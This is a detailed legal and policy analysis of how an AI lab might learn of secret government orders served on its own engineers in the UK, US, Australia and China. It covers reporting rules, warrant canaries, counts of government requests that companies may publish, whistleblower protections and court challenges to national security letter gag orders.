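A reporting rule depends on the engineer putting the contract before a criminal statute, which is a weak assumption. In Britain, telling a manager about an interception warrant carries up to five years in prison, while the worst the lab can do is fire the engineer. Any competent lawyer would advise the engineer to keep quiet. The courts wouldn't help the lab either, because British, American and Australian judges generally refuse to enforce a promise to commit a crime, and China's Civil Code generally voids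 agreements that violate mandatory rules of law. Choosing California law in the contract makes no difference, because British criminal law still applies to someone working in London.

The lab's lawyers would therefore add an exception for anything the law forbids staff to reveal. But an engineer who invokes that exception has more or less disclosed the order. The exception only works if staff can stay silent without giving a reason. The lab then can't tell a gagged engineer from one who has had no contact with officials, so it can't safely discipline either for saying nothing.

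The clause also needs an exception for employees who go to a regulator about the lab itself, because a duty to report every contact with a government could discourage them from raising concerns. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate whether the company had illegally restricted workers from speaking out about AI risks. Their letter, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, urged the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage staff from raising concerns with regulators.

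### When the lab insists on an answer

A general clause with both exceptions, written before any order exists, carries little legal risk for the lab. The risk grows when a manager suspects that a particular engineer is under an order and threatens to fire them unless they explain. Encouraging an offense is a crime in English law, and Australian federal law has a similar crime of urging one. American federal law punishes a person who induces a federal crime as if they had committed it. In China, illegally obtaining state secrets is itself a crime. Prosecutors would usually have to prove what the manager intended or believed, so a routine question from a manager who suspects nothing is fairly safe, while pressing an engineer who has just said they need a lawyer is much less safe.

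The answer might not help much anyway, because a lab lawyer who learned of a British warrant this way would also be gagged and couldn't tell the board.

Firing an employee for keeping silent under a gag order may be illegal. Employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, but the state's Labor Code forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break a state or federal law. That seems to protect an engineer in San Francisco who refuses to break a federal gag order. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) similarly forbids retaliation for refusing to participate in misconduct, which it defines to include breaking the law. British and Australian employees who qualify can claim unfair dismissal, and a tribunal would probably find it unfair to fire someone for obeying a criminal statute. An engineer might struggle to prove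 the case, though, because the main evidence is secret. In China, the dismissal might count as illegal retaliation for helping a state security organ.

A worried lab would do better to reduce access for a whole team, on general security grounds, than to interrogate one of its members.

### Measures that stay within the law

A lab has several options that don't require anyone to reveal a secret. How well they work depends on the country.

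| Measure | UK | US | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an official's first contact | Yes, until the engineer learns of a secret demand | Yes, until a gag applies or the official shares classified information | Yes, and usually afterwards too under Part 15 | Uncertain, because officials may treat the meeting as secret |
| See an independent lawyer | Yes for warrants and key notices | Yes for NSLs; FISA directives call for a lawyer with a clearance | Yes for Part 15; less clear for police assistance orders | General questions only |
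| Ask the authority to go to the company or permit disclosure | Yes; a Judicial Commissioner can permit disclosure of warrants and key notices | Yes | Yes | Possible, but no independent body can overrule a refusal |
| Name one cleared contact | With permission | With permission; most useful for FISA | Useful for Part 15; needs permission for police assistance orders | Unlikely to work for a foreign-owned lab |
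| Brief staff before and after travel | Before: yes. After: only about what isn't secret | Same as UK | Same as UK, with wider exceptions under Part 15 | Before: yes. After: risky for anyone who may return |

Early reporting depends on a gap between an official's first contact and the start of a secrecy duty. If a Home Office official calls a London engineer to ask for a meeting, the engineer does not yet know of any warrant and can normally tell the lab about the call. The lab should ask for a report the same day, limited to who called, from which agency and when. An agency that wants to bypass the lab can bring its document to the first meeting, which may reduce the gap to a few minutes.

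The rule should also list the specific events staff must report, rather than ask them to report anything "suspicious". ODNI's *Personnel Security* warns that when reporting requires a judgment call, people often hesitate or decide not to report.

Independent lawyers help even though they can't tell the lab what they hear. They can check whether a document is genuine, ask the agency for permission to inform the lab, and challenge an order in court where the law allows. They can also correct an official who demands more secrecy than the law requires. If an FBI agent has wrongly told the engineer to keep an NSL from the lab's lawyers, an outside lawyer could point out the mistake, and the lab could learn about the NSL the same day.

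The lab can pay for this advice, but the engineer has to be the client. American professional rules let a third party pay a lawyer if the client consents, the payer doesn't interfere, and the lawyer protects the client's confidences. But an invoice that named the engineer, or showed 12 hours' work on surveillance law in one week, could reveal what the lawyer had to keep secret. A fixed annual fee for a service open to all staff avoids this. In China, where the engineer can safely ask only general questions, the service would mostly give advice in advance.

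An engineer who receives a demand is probably safest asking the authority to deal with the company. This reveals nothing to an outsider, because the official already knows about the demand. A lab could give all its staff a card stating that they have no authority to grant access to its systems and that officials should contact the general counsel. In Britain, the engineer could use the card to remind an officer with a key notice that the law normally requires them to serve someone senior. The card can't force the officer to do so, and the engineer must still obey the notice in the meantime. In Shanghai, the engineer should ask whether the officers could contact the general counsel, since a flat refusal to deal with them might look like obstruction.

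A cleared contact is a named person, usually a lawyer, whom the government has vetted to receive classified information. Officials may be more willing to let an engineer tell this person about an order than tell "the company", but a clearance alone doesn't entitle the contact to hear about a particular order. Like Vodafone's cleared staff, the contact may also be unable to tell their own managers about demands. The lab can make the role more useful by giving the contact authority in advance to suspend an account or move a server without explaining why. Using that power to defeat a valid order might be obstruction, so the contact should keep it mainly for orders that are forged or exceed their legal limits.

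Briefings before a trip work for any destination because the traveler isn't yet under an order. A useful briefing would cover what the local legal documents look like, which lawyer to call and what the traveler may tell the lab. Debriefings are less reliable. Returning home makes prosecution harder but doesn't necessarily end the duty of secrecy, and an engineer with relatives in Shanghai has good reason to keep quiet even in San Francisco. Suspending the traveler's access to production servers during the trip helps more than a briefing or debriefing, since the traveler then has little to hand over.

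### What security-clearance holders must report

A US government reporting rule that took effect in June 2017 covers anyone with access to classified information or in a sensitive government position, including contractors. An official briefing, ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, explains that these people must report private contact with known or suspected foreign intelligence services, as well as attempts to blackmail or coerce them into giving up protected information. They need advance approval for private foreign travel, get a security briefing before each trip, and must report itinerary changes within five business days of returning. ODNI's briefing warns that foreign intelligence services may approach them even in countries friendly to the United States.

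Collecting this information takes a lot of work. *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, from DCSA, the defense agency that handles vetting, explains that private industry has more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites. After the rule for contractors took effect, the Defense Department gave those it oversees up to 18 months to start reporting foreign travel, while DCSA built a tool to handle the volume of reports. An AI lab would receive far fewer reports but would still need someone to read them.

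Unlike a lab's contract, SEAD 3 is a government rule, and someone who breaks it can lose their clearance. It deals with foreign approaches, so a cleared engineer in San Francisco who received a FISA directive from their own government would have no foreign contact to report. The same engineer on a visit to Shanghai could face a conflict of laws, with the United States requiring them to report a meeting that China required them to keep secret.

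Evidence on whether staff comply with reporting rules is discouraging but indirect. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) checked whether serious events recorded in five US defense databases also appeared in the Defense Department's personnel security system. It found no matching report for 66–73% of criminal investigations and 91–98% of positive drug tests. Across all event types, the share missing ranged from 65% to 99%.

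These figures don't measure how often people report themselves. A record could be missing because the person said nothing, a commander kept quiet or a security manager never entered it. In many cases, some part of the military already knew about the event but the security staff didn't. Companies have the same kind of partial knowledge. Most of the data also came from before SEAD 3 took effect. Dickerhoof and colleagues did not measure reports of foreign contacts, and they noted that a failure to report blackmail would be hard to detect unless someone else, such as a friend, later revealed it.

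The government now also runs automated checks on cleared staff. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) separates alerts about matters someone had already reported from alerts about new ones, and finds that the checks keep producing useful information nobody had reported. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones estimated from the council's chart that new alerts peaked near 125,000 in the summer quarter of 2025 and were about 53,000 in the first quarter of 2026. An alert only prompts someone to review the case. Jones points out that the duty to report still applies alongside the checks. That duty matters most for contacts such as a quiet conversation with an intelligence officer, which record checks are unlikely to pick up.

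When staff report few approaches, a lab learns little from a year without reports. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an official approached someone on its server team this year, and that staff report one approach in ten. A year without reports should lower its estimate only to about 9%. If staff reported eight approaches in ten, the estimate should fall to about 2%. If a gag applies and everyone obeys it, the reporting rate is zero, and the lab learns nothing from the absence of reports. Asking staff to sign regular statements that they have received no demands has the same problems as warrant canaries, which the next section covers.

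### What AI labs publish

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights described 38 ways an attacker might steal them and set out five levels of security. Its recommendations included reducing the number of people with access to weights and setting up insider-threat programs. Both steps limit what an engineer can do under a secret order, whether or not the engineer reports it. Later documents from the labs cover monitoring and raising concerns. One of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, has appendix sections on security monitoring, the internal use of its coding tool and the security of model weights.

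No leading AI lab appears to publish a rule requiring staff to report government demands made to them personally. Labs may have such rules internally, and they have some reason not to publicize them.

The closest published rule is probably in OpenAI's January 2026 policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that urges labs to publish such policies, considers it the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). OpenAI expects staff to report possible misconduct, such as improper system access, bypassing access controls and taking internal information out of the company. They can use an anonymous hotline, though anonymity wouldn't release an engineer from a gag order. Staff may also go to outside authorities without notifying OpenAI in advance, so a blanket rule requiring them to report government contacts would contradict the policy.

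The policy could still help OpenAI detect secret orders through the engineer's colleagues. A colleague who sees the engineer copying files at night, and knows nothing about an order, is normally free to report the copying in any of the four countries. But the colleague has to know where to report it. According to ODNI, coworkers said after several espionage cases that they had noticed unusual behavior but didn't know how to report it, or to whom.

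Anthropic has published a procedure for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages serious AI risks. As AIWI points out, the procedure is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not made public at the time. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) links to half-yearly reports on government requests for data. Those reports cover requests the company processes, so they would miss a demand that an employee had to hide from the company.

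### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI lab employees who report serious dangers, whether inside or outside the company. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them (such as a manager), or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

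The subject of the report is a bigger obstacle. The employee must reasonably believe the information shows either a breach of the state's rules for frontier developers, or a specific and substantial danger from the developer's activities because of a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to, for example, give expert-level help with a biological weapon. An order to copy one customer's conversations doesn't meet this test.

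An order to create a way into servers that hold a dangerous model's weights might meet that standard. The definition includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, and the engineer could argue that the new access makes the storage unsafe. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which must cover the security of unreleased weights, so the engineer could argue that the order would make the lab break its own framework. The state would reply that any danger comes from its order, not the developer's activities, and that a transfer made under a lawful order is not unauthorized. No court seems to have settled this.

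Even a successful argument would leave the engineer open to prosecution. SB 53 restricts what the developer can do to its employee, but a lab that wants to hear about secret orders is unlikely to punish someone for reporting one. California can't excuse a breach of a federal gag order, because federal law prevails when the two conflict, and it has even less power over British or Chinese secrecy law.

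Many engineers would fall outside SB 53 anyway. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law applies only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, which would usually exclude staff hired by a subsidiary in London, Sydney or Shanghai. SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds that definition ambiguous, so an engineer who maintains servers may not know whether it covers them.

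British whistleblower law is even less helpful. The Employment Rights Act 1996 doesn't protect disclosures that are themselves crimes, so it doesn't cover an engineer who tells the lab about a warrant. Revealing a technical capability notice isn't a crime, but the Act protects the engineer only if they reasonably believe that the information shows wrongdoing or danger, and a valid notice doesn't normally show either.

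Australia's Corporations Act goes further on paper, since it can protect whistleblowers from criminal liability and lets them report to a senior manager. But it covers misconduct or an improper state of affairs at a company, and a lawful police order to one of the company's engineers is hard to describe as either. An engineer who thinks the order is unlawful has a better argument for protection, but should consult an independent lawyer before telling the lab.

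## Warrant canaries and published counts

A warrant canary is a company's regularly published statement that it has received no secret order. If the company stops publishing it, readers can guess that an order has arrived. Companies have used canaries mainly to warn customers, and false alarms have been common. An employer could ask each employee to sign a similar statement every month, but that would put the legal risk on the employee, and the employer would probably learn little.

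### How a canary works

The company publishes a dated statement listing the kinds of demand it has not received. IVPN's *Warrant Canary* is a typical example. Each month IVPN, which sells a service that hides customers' internet traffic, declares that it has received no warrants and had no searches or seizures. It includes headlines from a major news source to show that the statement wasn't prepared in advance. It also adds a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. If a demand arrives with a gag order, the company doesn't publish the next statement.

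If a company's website says it "has never received" a secret order, the claim becomes false as soon as an order arrives, and the company has to take it down or leave a false statement up. A statement that the company had received no secret orders as of June 30 stays true even if one arrives later, so the company can leave it up without updating it.

IVPN acknowledges that a signature doesn't stop someone from forcing the company to sign a false statement. SpiderOak, an American cloud-backup company, made this harder. One employee wrote and signed the canary, then sent it to two colleagues in other parts of the world to sign. The process was slow because the signers kept their keys on offline machines, according to a company statement reported by the technology site PiunikaWeb.

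Canaries can also be slow by design. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, advises companies that receive a gagged demand to ask a court to rule that they need not publish a falsehood. To leave time for this, EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* suggests publishing each statement at least a few months after the period it covers. If a company covers six months in each statement and waits three more to publish it, its customers would have no hint of a January order until October.

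### Can silence break a gag order?

The usual legal argument for canaries comes from American law and has three premises:

1. Before a demand arrives, no gag applies, so a company may truthfully say that it has received none.
2. Once a demand arrives, the gag forbids the company to reveal it, but a company that publishes nothing reveals nothing.
3. The government can't force the company to publish a statement that the company knows is false.

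The last premise rests on the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak. EFF cites New Hampshire, which could not require its citizens to have "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. Courts have sometimes let the government require statements in advertising and packaging, such as cigarette warnings, but have tended to insist that those statements be true. EFF found no case in which a court had upheld a compelled lie.

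The claim about silence is weaker, because silence can carry a message if people have agreed beforehand on what it means. A company that tells readers what a missing statement means, and then stops publishing it when an FBI letter arrives, has arguably told them about the letter. Moxie Marlinspike, a security researcher and co-founder of the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had spoken to thought removing a canary would probably have the same legal consequences as openly announcing the order.

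EFF also argues that a canary doesn't obstruct justice, because its purpose is to inform public debate about surveillance, not to harm a case. This argument is persuasive for a company with millions of users, because its canary doesn't reveal whom the government is investigating. It would be much less persuasive for an engineer who signals to their employer that they have received a specific order.

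Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to a compelled lie, which would require the government to show that the measure serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. She thinks the government might fail on tailoring, because it already lets companies report secret demands in broad numerical ranges and could offer that option instead of compelling a lie. The government could reply that switching from "zero" to a range would itself reveal the first order. Wexler acknowledges this possible reply, and concedes that a court that upheld a gag under strict scrutiny would probably let the government compel a false canary too.

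By 2014 no court had upheld a canary, and none seems to have decided since whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a false one. The next section covers Twitter's 2014 suit, which Just Security described as a request for judicial approval of a canary. Companies outside the United States can't rely on the First Amendment. British human-rights law protects free expression but allows restrictions for national security, so a London company would have less reason to expect a court to rule in its favor.

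### What happened to real canaries

In November 2013, Apple published a statement that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, the law behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. On September 18, 2014, the statement disappeared, and observers speculated that Apple had received such an order. Wexler concluded that the disappearance was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the format of Apple's reports.

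Reddit's canary was missing from the transparency report it published in 2016. Meyer (2016), in *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order*, took this to strongly imply that Reddit had received an NSL in the previous year. That was a reasonable guess, but the canary's absence couldn't show how many demands Reddit had received, which agency had sent them or whose data it wanted.

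The case of Riseup, an email provider for activists, is more informative because Riseup later explained what had happened. It had last updated its canary on August 16, 2016, and by November users were worried. On November 24 it tweeted that there was "no need for panic" and that its earlier tweets had no hidden meaning. The Intercept's *Something Happened to Activist Email Provider Riseup, but It Hasn't Been Compromised* (2016) pointed out that Riseup had updated the canary ten times, at intervals from just over two months to more than four. The November gap was therefore within the usual range. Riseup also told the reporter that it had never received an NSL, a FISA order or any other national security order.

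In February 2017, Riseup (2017) revealed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants in ordinary criminal cases. One concerned the contact address of a group that extorted money by threatening to overwhelm websites with traffic, and the other concerned an account used for ransomware. Riseup complied after exhausting its legal options, to avoid punishment for contempt of court. It hadn't updated the canary because of the gag. Its November denial had covered only national security orders, so a careful reader could have noticed that it didn't rule out an ordinary warrant.

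The canary lapsed because of a real gag order, so in one sense it worked, but Riseup thought the lapse had frightened users over something minor. The wording was so broad that any new statement would have broken the gag, so Riseup replaced the canary with one that covers only significant events that could compromise Riseup's security. The new version no longer mentions gag orders, NSLs or FISA orders. It should cause fewer false alarms, but users can no longer learn about most secret demands from it.

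SpiderOak stopped publishing its canary in August 2018 and said a six-monthly transparency report would replace it. In *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, the security expert Schneier (2018) first thought that the canary seemed to have worked. When the company explained that the canary had merely changed, Schneier, who had never fully trusted canaries, replied that SpiderOak had either received an NSL and had to pretend otherwise or misunderstood how canaries work, but nobody outside the company could tell which.

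EFF and four partners, including the Freedom of the Press Foundation, had set up Canary Watch to track such changes. The project began with 11 canaries and had almost 70 when it closed about a year later, in 2016. EFF called it a success that had run its course, but its account shows how unreliable the canaries were. Companies changed the wording slightly, moved the page, or published days or weeks late. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged. Others were hard to monitor automatically because they existed only as images or were updated once a year. EFF concluded that readers couldn't know for certain what a missing canary meant while gag orders remained in force.

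Some companies still publish warrant canaries. Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026), dated June 30, states that the data company has received no NSLs or FISA orders "to the best of our knowledge". Sayari reissues the statement every quarter with oversight from its lawyers. SoftIron, a technology company, also promised quarterly statements, but the latest one listed in its *Warrant Canary* (2024) is from December 1, 2024. The gap doesn't show that SoftIron received an order, because the person who maintained the page may have left or the company may have lost interest.

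No leading AI lab seems to advertise a warrant canary. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests instead. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content such as users' conversations, 620 for other account information and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data*, which covers the second half of 2025, lists 75 requests for content and deals with national security letters and FISA requests separately because of US reporting rules. In its fourth *Government Requests Report*, Anthropic promises to notify affected users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. A line reporting zero national security requests every six months would work much like a canary.

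### What companies may count

American companies can publish the number of national security letters and FISA orders they receive only in ranges. The government agreed to this in January 2014, and Congress wrote a version of it into law the next year. A company can combine all its national security requests for six months and report the total in bands of 250, starting with 0–249, so a company that received one letter can publish the same figure as a company that received 200. The law also allows bands of 100 for a combined yearly total.

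EFF argues that reporting a range that starts at zero still reveals that a company has received a request, because a company with none could just report zero and would have no reason to use the government's formula. Pinterest reported "National security: 0" from 2013, then changed to 0–249 in 2015, which EFF saw as a strong implication that a request had arrived. But a cautious lawyer might choose the official wording for a company that has received nothing. Brightidea's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 lists no ordinary requests from US authorities, then states that federal law restricts what the company can reveal about national security requests. That statement could be a hint that it has received one, or just standard wording.

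British rules are stricter. *The Investigatory Powers (Disclosure of Statistical Information) Regulations 2018* let operators publish how many interception and equipment interference warrants they have helped with, in ranges of 500 or 1,000. Each figure must cover six months, and the operator must wait another six months before publishing it. After helping with a warrant for the first time, an operator can't publish any of these statistics for 18 months.

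The rules on warrants don't seem to stop a lab that has never received one from saying so twice a year. After its first warrant, the lab could no longer truthfully repeat the claim, and the 18-month rule would prevent it from switching to "0–499", so it would have to stop publishing. Readers might notice, as they would with a canary. The regulations don't address this, and they don't cover technical capability notices.

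Australian companies can publish exactly how many technical assistance requests, technical assistance notices and technical capability notices they received over a period of at least six months, even if the number is zero. They can report each type separately but can't break the totals down by agency. The Department of Home Affairs presents this as a way for companies to reassure customers that nobody has asked them for help. A lab in Sydney would not need a canary for these orders, because it could lawfully publish that it had received one.

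The same rule could help an engineer if an agency insisted on treating them as the provider. The engineer could apparently tell the lab, "I received one notice in the last six months." But the rule doesn't apply to assistance orders under the Surveillance Devices Act.

Another Australian law rules out canaries for one kind of order. Agencies may need a journalist information warrant to search phone and internet records for a journalist's source. Under section 182A of the country's interception law, anyone who reveals the "existence or non-existence" of such a warrant can go to prison for up to two years, with limited exceptions. A phone company that announced it had never received one would normally be committing a crime. Section 181B uses the same words for most of the ordinary authorizations police use to get such records. These sections are a statutory version of "neither confirm nor deny",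 a government's policy of refusing to say whether a secret order or operation exists.

| Country | What a company may count | Precision | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | NSLs and FISA orders | Ranges, such as 0–249 for a combined six-month total | Usually every six months |
| UK | Interception and equipment interference warrants, but not capability notices | Ranges of 500 or 1,000 | Six months after the period ends, and at least 18 months after first helping |
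| Australia | Requests and notices under Part 15 | Exact totals, including zero | Any period of at least six months |
| China | No permission to publish counts in the three laws described earlier | None | None |

In China, a count of intelligence requests could itself be a state secret, and so could the reason a canary had lapsed.

### Britain's defense for automatic warnings

A canary depends on someone deciding not to publish, whereas software can send a warning automatically. British law makes some allowance for this. Under section 54(5) of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, a person accused of revealing a secret key notice has a defense if they can show that the disclosure came entirely from software designed to indicate that a key is no longer secure, and that they could not reasonably have prevented it after learning of the notice.

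Suppose a lab's key-management system alerts the security team whenever someone exports a key. A London engineer receives a secret key notice and exports the key for the police, which triggers the alert. If the engineer had no way to turn it off, the defense should apply. An engineer who could easily have disabled it would probably lose the defense, so a lab that wants these alerts to keep working under a gag order should let only other people disable them. The engineer would then need a colleague's help to suppress the alert, and permission to tell that colleague about the notice.

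The defense is narrow. It applies to key notices but not to warrants, which have their own defense for disclosures that a person could not have prevented. The software must be designed to detect insecure keys, so a general alert about large downloads might not qualify. If the engineer hands over readable data but not the key, the key may still be secure and the software may have nothing to detect. A monthly canary that lapses because the engineer didn't click "confirm" wouldn't qualify, since that disclosure depends partly on the engineer's choice.

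Wexler calls systems of this kind "disclosure by design". One example is a tripwire that notifies a user whenever anyone opens the user's data. A company under a secret order could remove the tripwire before opening the data, but the user could hire an outside firm to request data regularly and check that the alert still works. To prevent such disclosure, Wexler argues, the government would have to control how companies design their systems before it had sent them any order. A lab could test its internal alerts the same way, for example by having someone export a dummy key each week.

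### Asking every employee to sign

A company's canary and its published counts both omit any order that an engineer has to hide from the company. A canary published by the storage company rsync.net, which EFF quotes, stated that no warrants had ever been served on the company or its "principals or employees", though the company could hardly be sure about its employees. Sayari's canary is more careful because it includes the phrase "to the best of our knowledge", but customers may not realize that this leaves out orders employees have to keep secret from the company.

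To cover employees, a lab could ask everyone with access to its production servers to sign a statement on the first of each month, such as "I have received no secret government demand concerning my work." Suppose an agency shows the London engineer an interception warrant on the 12th. When the next statement is due, signing it would be a lie, and refusing could unlawfully reveal the warrant.

Signing keeps the secret but means lying to the lab. If the lab found out, it might treat the lie as grounds for dismissal. The lab could also pass the false answer on, for example by using the forms to reassure a customer or an investor. The engineer can't assume that the gag excuses all this, because it isn't clear that a duty to keep a warrant secret includes a duty to sign false statements about it.

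Refusing is honest but may reveal the warrant. If the lab has told staff to leave the form blank when they are under a secret order, a blank form is a prearranged signal. A British prosecutor could argue that sending it is an unauthorized disclosure. A San Francisco engineer under a FISA directive could argue that punishing the refusal would amount to compelling a lie. No court seems to have tested that argument for a company, let alone for an employee whose signal points to one particular operation.

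The engineer could also not submit the form and hope that this looks like forgetfulness, which would work only if many other people forget too. This is probably safer than openly refusing, because a prosecutor would have to show that the engineer meant to send a signal.

A company with a canary can follow EFF's advice and go to court before the next statement is due. The engineer may have only a few days, and may not be allowed to consult the lab's lawyers. The lab also runs the same legal risks as it would if it pressed an engineer for an answer.

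A safer form would read, "I have reported every government approach that I am legally free to report." An engineer under a valid gag order could sign this truthfully. The lab would learn nothing about the order, but signing the form would remind other staff of the reporting rule.

### What a missing signature would mean

Even if the riskier form were legal, it would be a weak signal. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 1% are under secret orders. Half of those people leave the form unsigned, and 2% of everyone else forget to sign it. These figures are illustrative, and 1% is probably far too high for most labs.

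| | Unsigned | Signed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a secret order | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not under a secret order | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| Total | about 25 | about 975 | 1,000 |

About 25 forms would be missing, and 5 of them would belong to people under orders. A missing form therefore raises the chance that a person is under an order from 1% to about 20%, but about four in five people with missing forms would not be under one. A signed form lowers the chance only to about 0.5%, because half of the people under orders sign anyway.

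The result depends heavily on how common secret orders are. If only one employee in 10,000 is under an order, and the other figures stay the same, the chance that an employee with a missing form is under an order is about 0.25%. Repeating the exercise every month creates more false alarms. If each month's lapses are independent, about 22% of employees with no order would forget at least once a year, which is more than 200 people in a lab of 1,000.

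The lab could reduce the false alarms by sending reminders. If, after a reminder, only 0.1% of employees without orders failed to sign and half of those under orders refused to, a missing form would mean about an 83% chance of a secret order. But failing to sign would then reveal almost as much as telling a manager, and a prosecutor could much more easily call it a disclosure. The engineer's lawyer might well advise signing, and if everyone under an order took that advice, the only missing forms would come from employees without orders.

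## Court challenges: who can bring one, and what it reveals

A lab can't ask a court to lift a secret order it has never heard of. Most known challenges to gag orders came from companies that had received the orders, so someone in charge knew from the start. No published case seems to involve an employee who had to hide an order from an employer. A lab that suspects an order has little chance in an American court. A British tribunal will investigate the lab's complaint, but may not tell the lab what it finds. Outsiders, such as campaign groups, can sometimes challenge a surveillance power after the press has reported on its use.

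### The first NSL recipients to sue

In early 2004, the FBI delivered a national security letter to Nicholas Merrill, who ran Calyx, a small internet company in New York. The letter demanded a customer's records and forbade Merrill to tell anyone. Merrill consulted lawyers, although the law then had no exception for talking to lawyers, and sued as "John Doe" with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. In September 2004, a federal judge, Victor Marrero, held the statute authorizing these letters unconstitutional, partly because its gag was permanent and partly because recipients had no real way to get a court to review the demand. Merrill still had to keep quiet while the government appealed.

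The second challenge came from Library Connection, which ran a shared computer system for 26 Connecticut libraries. It received an NSL in July 2005, and four of its librarians decided to fight it. They had to watch their own hearing in Bridgeport by video from a courthouse in Hartford, in case someone recognized them. In September, a judge found that the gag probably violated the First Amendment, but it stayed in force during the government's appeal. By then the New York Times had worked out Library Connection's name from carelessly redacted court records, but the librarians remained gagged while Congress debated renewing the law. The government gave up the gag in April 2006, weeks after the renewal passed, and the librarians spoke publicly in May.

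The 2006 law let recipients ask a court to lift a gag, but the process favored the government. A judge could lift the gag only if there was no reason to believe that disclosure might cause harm. If a senior official certified that disclosure might endanger national security or diplomatic relations, the judge had to accept the certification unless the official had acted in bad faith.

In December 2008, the federal appeals court for New York and Connecticut ruled on Merrill's case under the new law in *Doe v. Mukasey*. It held that the government, not the recipient, must start the court review and must show a good reason for secrecy. It also struck down the rule that made officials' certifications conclusive. But it didn't abolish the gags, and it suggested that the FBI could give each recipient about ten days to object, then go to court within about 30 days if the recipient did.

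Merrill had won an important ruling but still couldn't identify himself. Judge Marrero upheld the gag under the new standard in 2009. A settlement in August 2010 let Merrill say that he had received an NSL. After another court victory, he was free to reveal everything in it starting on November 30, 2015, almost twelve years after it arrived. The FBI had asked for far more than a name and address, including records of online purchases and of the internet addresses the customer had contacted. It dropped its demand for the records in 2006, but parts of the gag lasted nine more years.

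### How a recipient can make the government justify a gag

Congress wrote a version of the appeals court's suggestion into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Under section 3511 of title 18, the procedure for an NSL gag is now:

1. The recipient tells the government that it wants a court to review the gag, or files its own petition.
2. If the recipient has notified the government, the government has 30 days to ask a federal district court for a nondisclosure order.
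3. The government gives the court a certification from a senior official, with specific facts showing why disclosure may cause one of the four harms that justify an NSL gag.
4. The judge decides whether there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause that harm. If there is, the judge must issue the order, with conditions that suit the circumstances.

The gag stays in force throughout the challenge. The statute requires judges to rule "expeditiously" but sets no deadline, and they can examine secret evidence without the recipient present. The government also needs only "reason to believe" that harm "may" result, which is an easy standard to meet. Still, objecting requires little more than a letter from the recipient, and it forces an official to give reasons to someone outside the FBI.

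A recipient can separately ask the court to cancel or narrow the demand for records if complying would be unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. A lab might be willing to hand over one customer's billing address but still want to tell the customer. It could then comply with the demand and contest only the gag.

Both options belong to the letter's "recipient." If an FBI agent hands an engineer an NSL meant for the lab, the lab is probably the recipient, but it can't object until the engineer passes the letter on.

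### Later rulings favored the government

In 2013, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the older NSL rules were unconstitutional in a case brought by an anonymous company. Congress changed the law while the government's appeal was pending. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the new version in *In re National Security Letter*. The companies in the case were CREDO Mobile, a phone company, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

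The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because an NSL gag restricts speech based on its content. It upheld the law because officials must assess each gag individually and recipients can get a judge to review it. When the companies objected that a gag could last indefinitely, the court replied that a judge could require the government to keep justifying it at regular intervals. This partly fills the gap left by the FBI's own reviews, but only in cases that reach court.

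| Recipient | Received an NSL | Could first say so | Time silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Merrill | Early 2004 | August 2010; all contents from November 2015 | About six and a half years |
| Library Connection | July 2005 | May 2006 | About ten months |
| CREDO Mobile | 2013 or earlier | November 2016 | More than three years |
| Cloudflare | Early 2013 | January 2017 | Almost four years |

These recipients are unusual because they went to court, and some were freed from their gag orders earlier as a result. A company that complied in 2004 without a challenge might still be under a gag order.

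Twitter's case concerned request totals rather than a particular letter. In 2014 the company wanted to publish how many national security requests it had received in the second half of 2013, more precisely than the government's ranges allowed. The FBI refused, and Twitter sued that October. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the government could keep the exact figures secret because they might help foreign adversaries see where surveillance was concentrated. The court had read classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers, including one with a security clearance, were not allowed to see. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The ruling makes it harder to defend a canary that reveals request counts.

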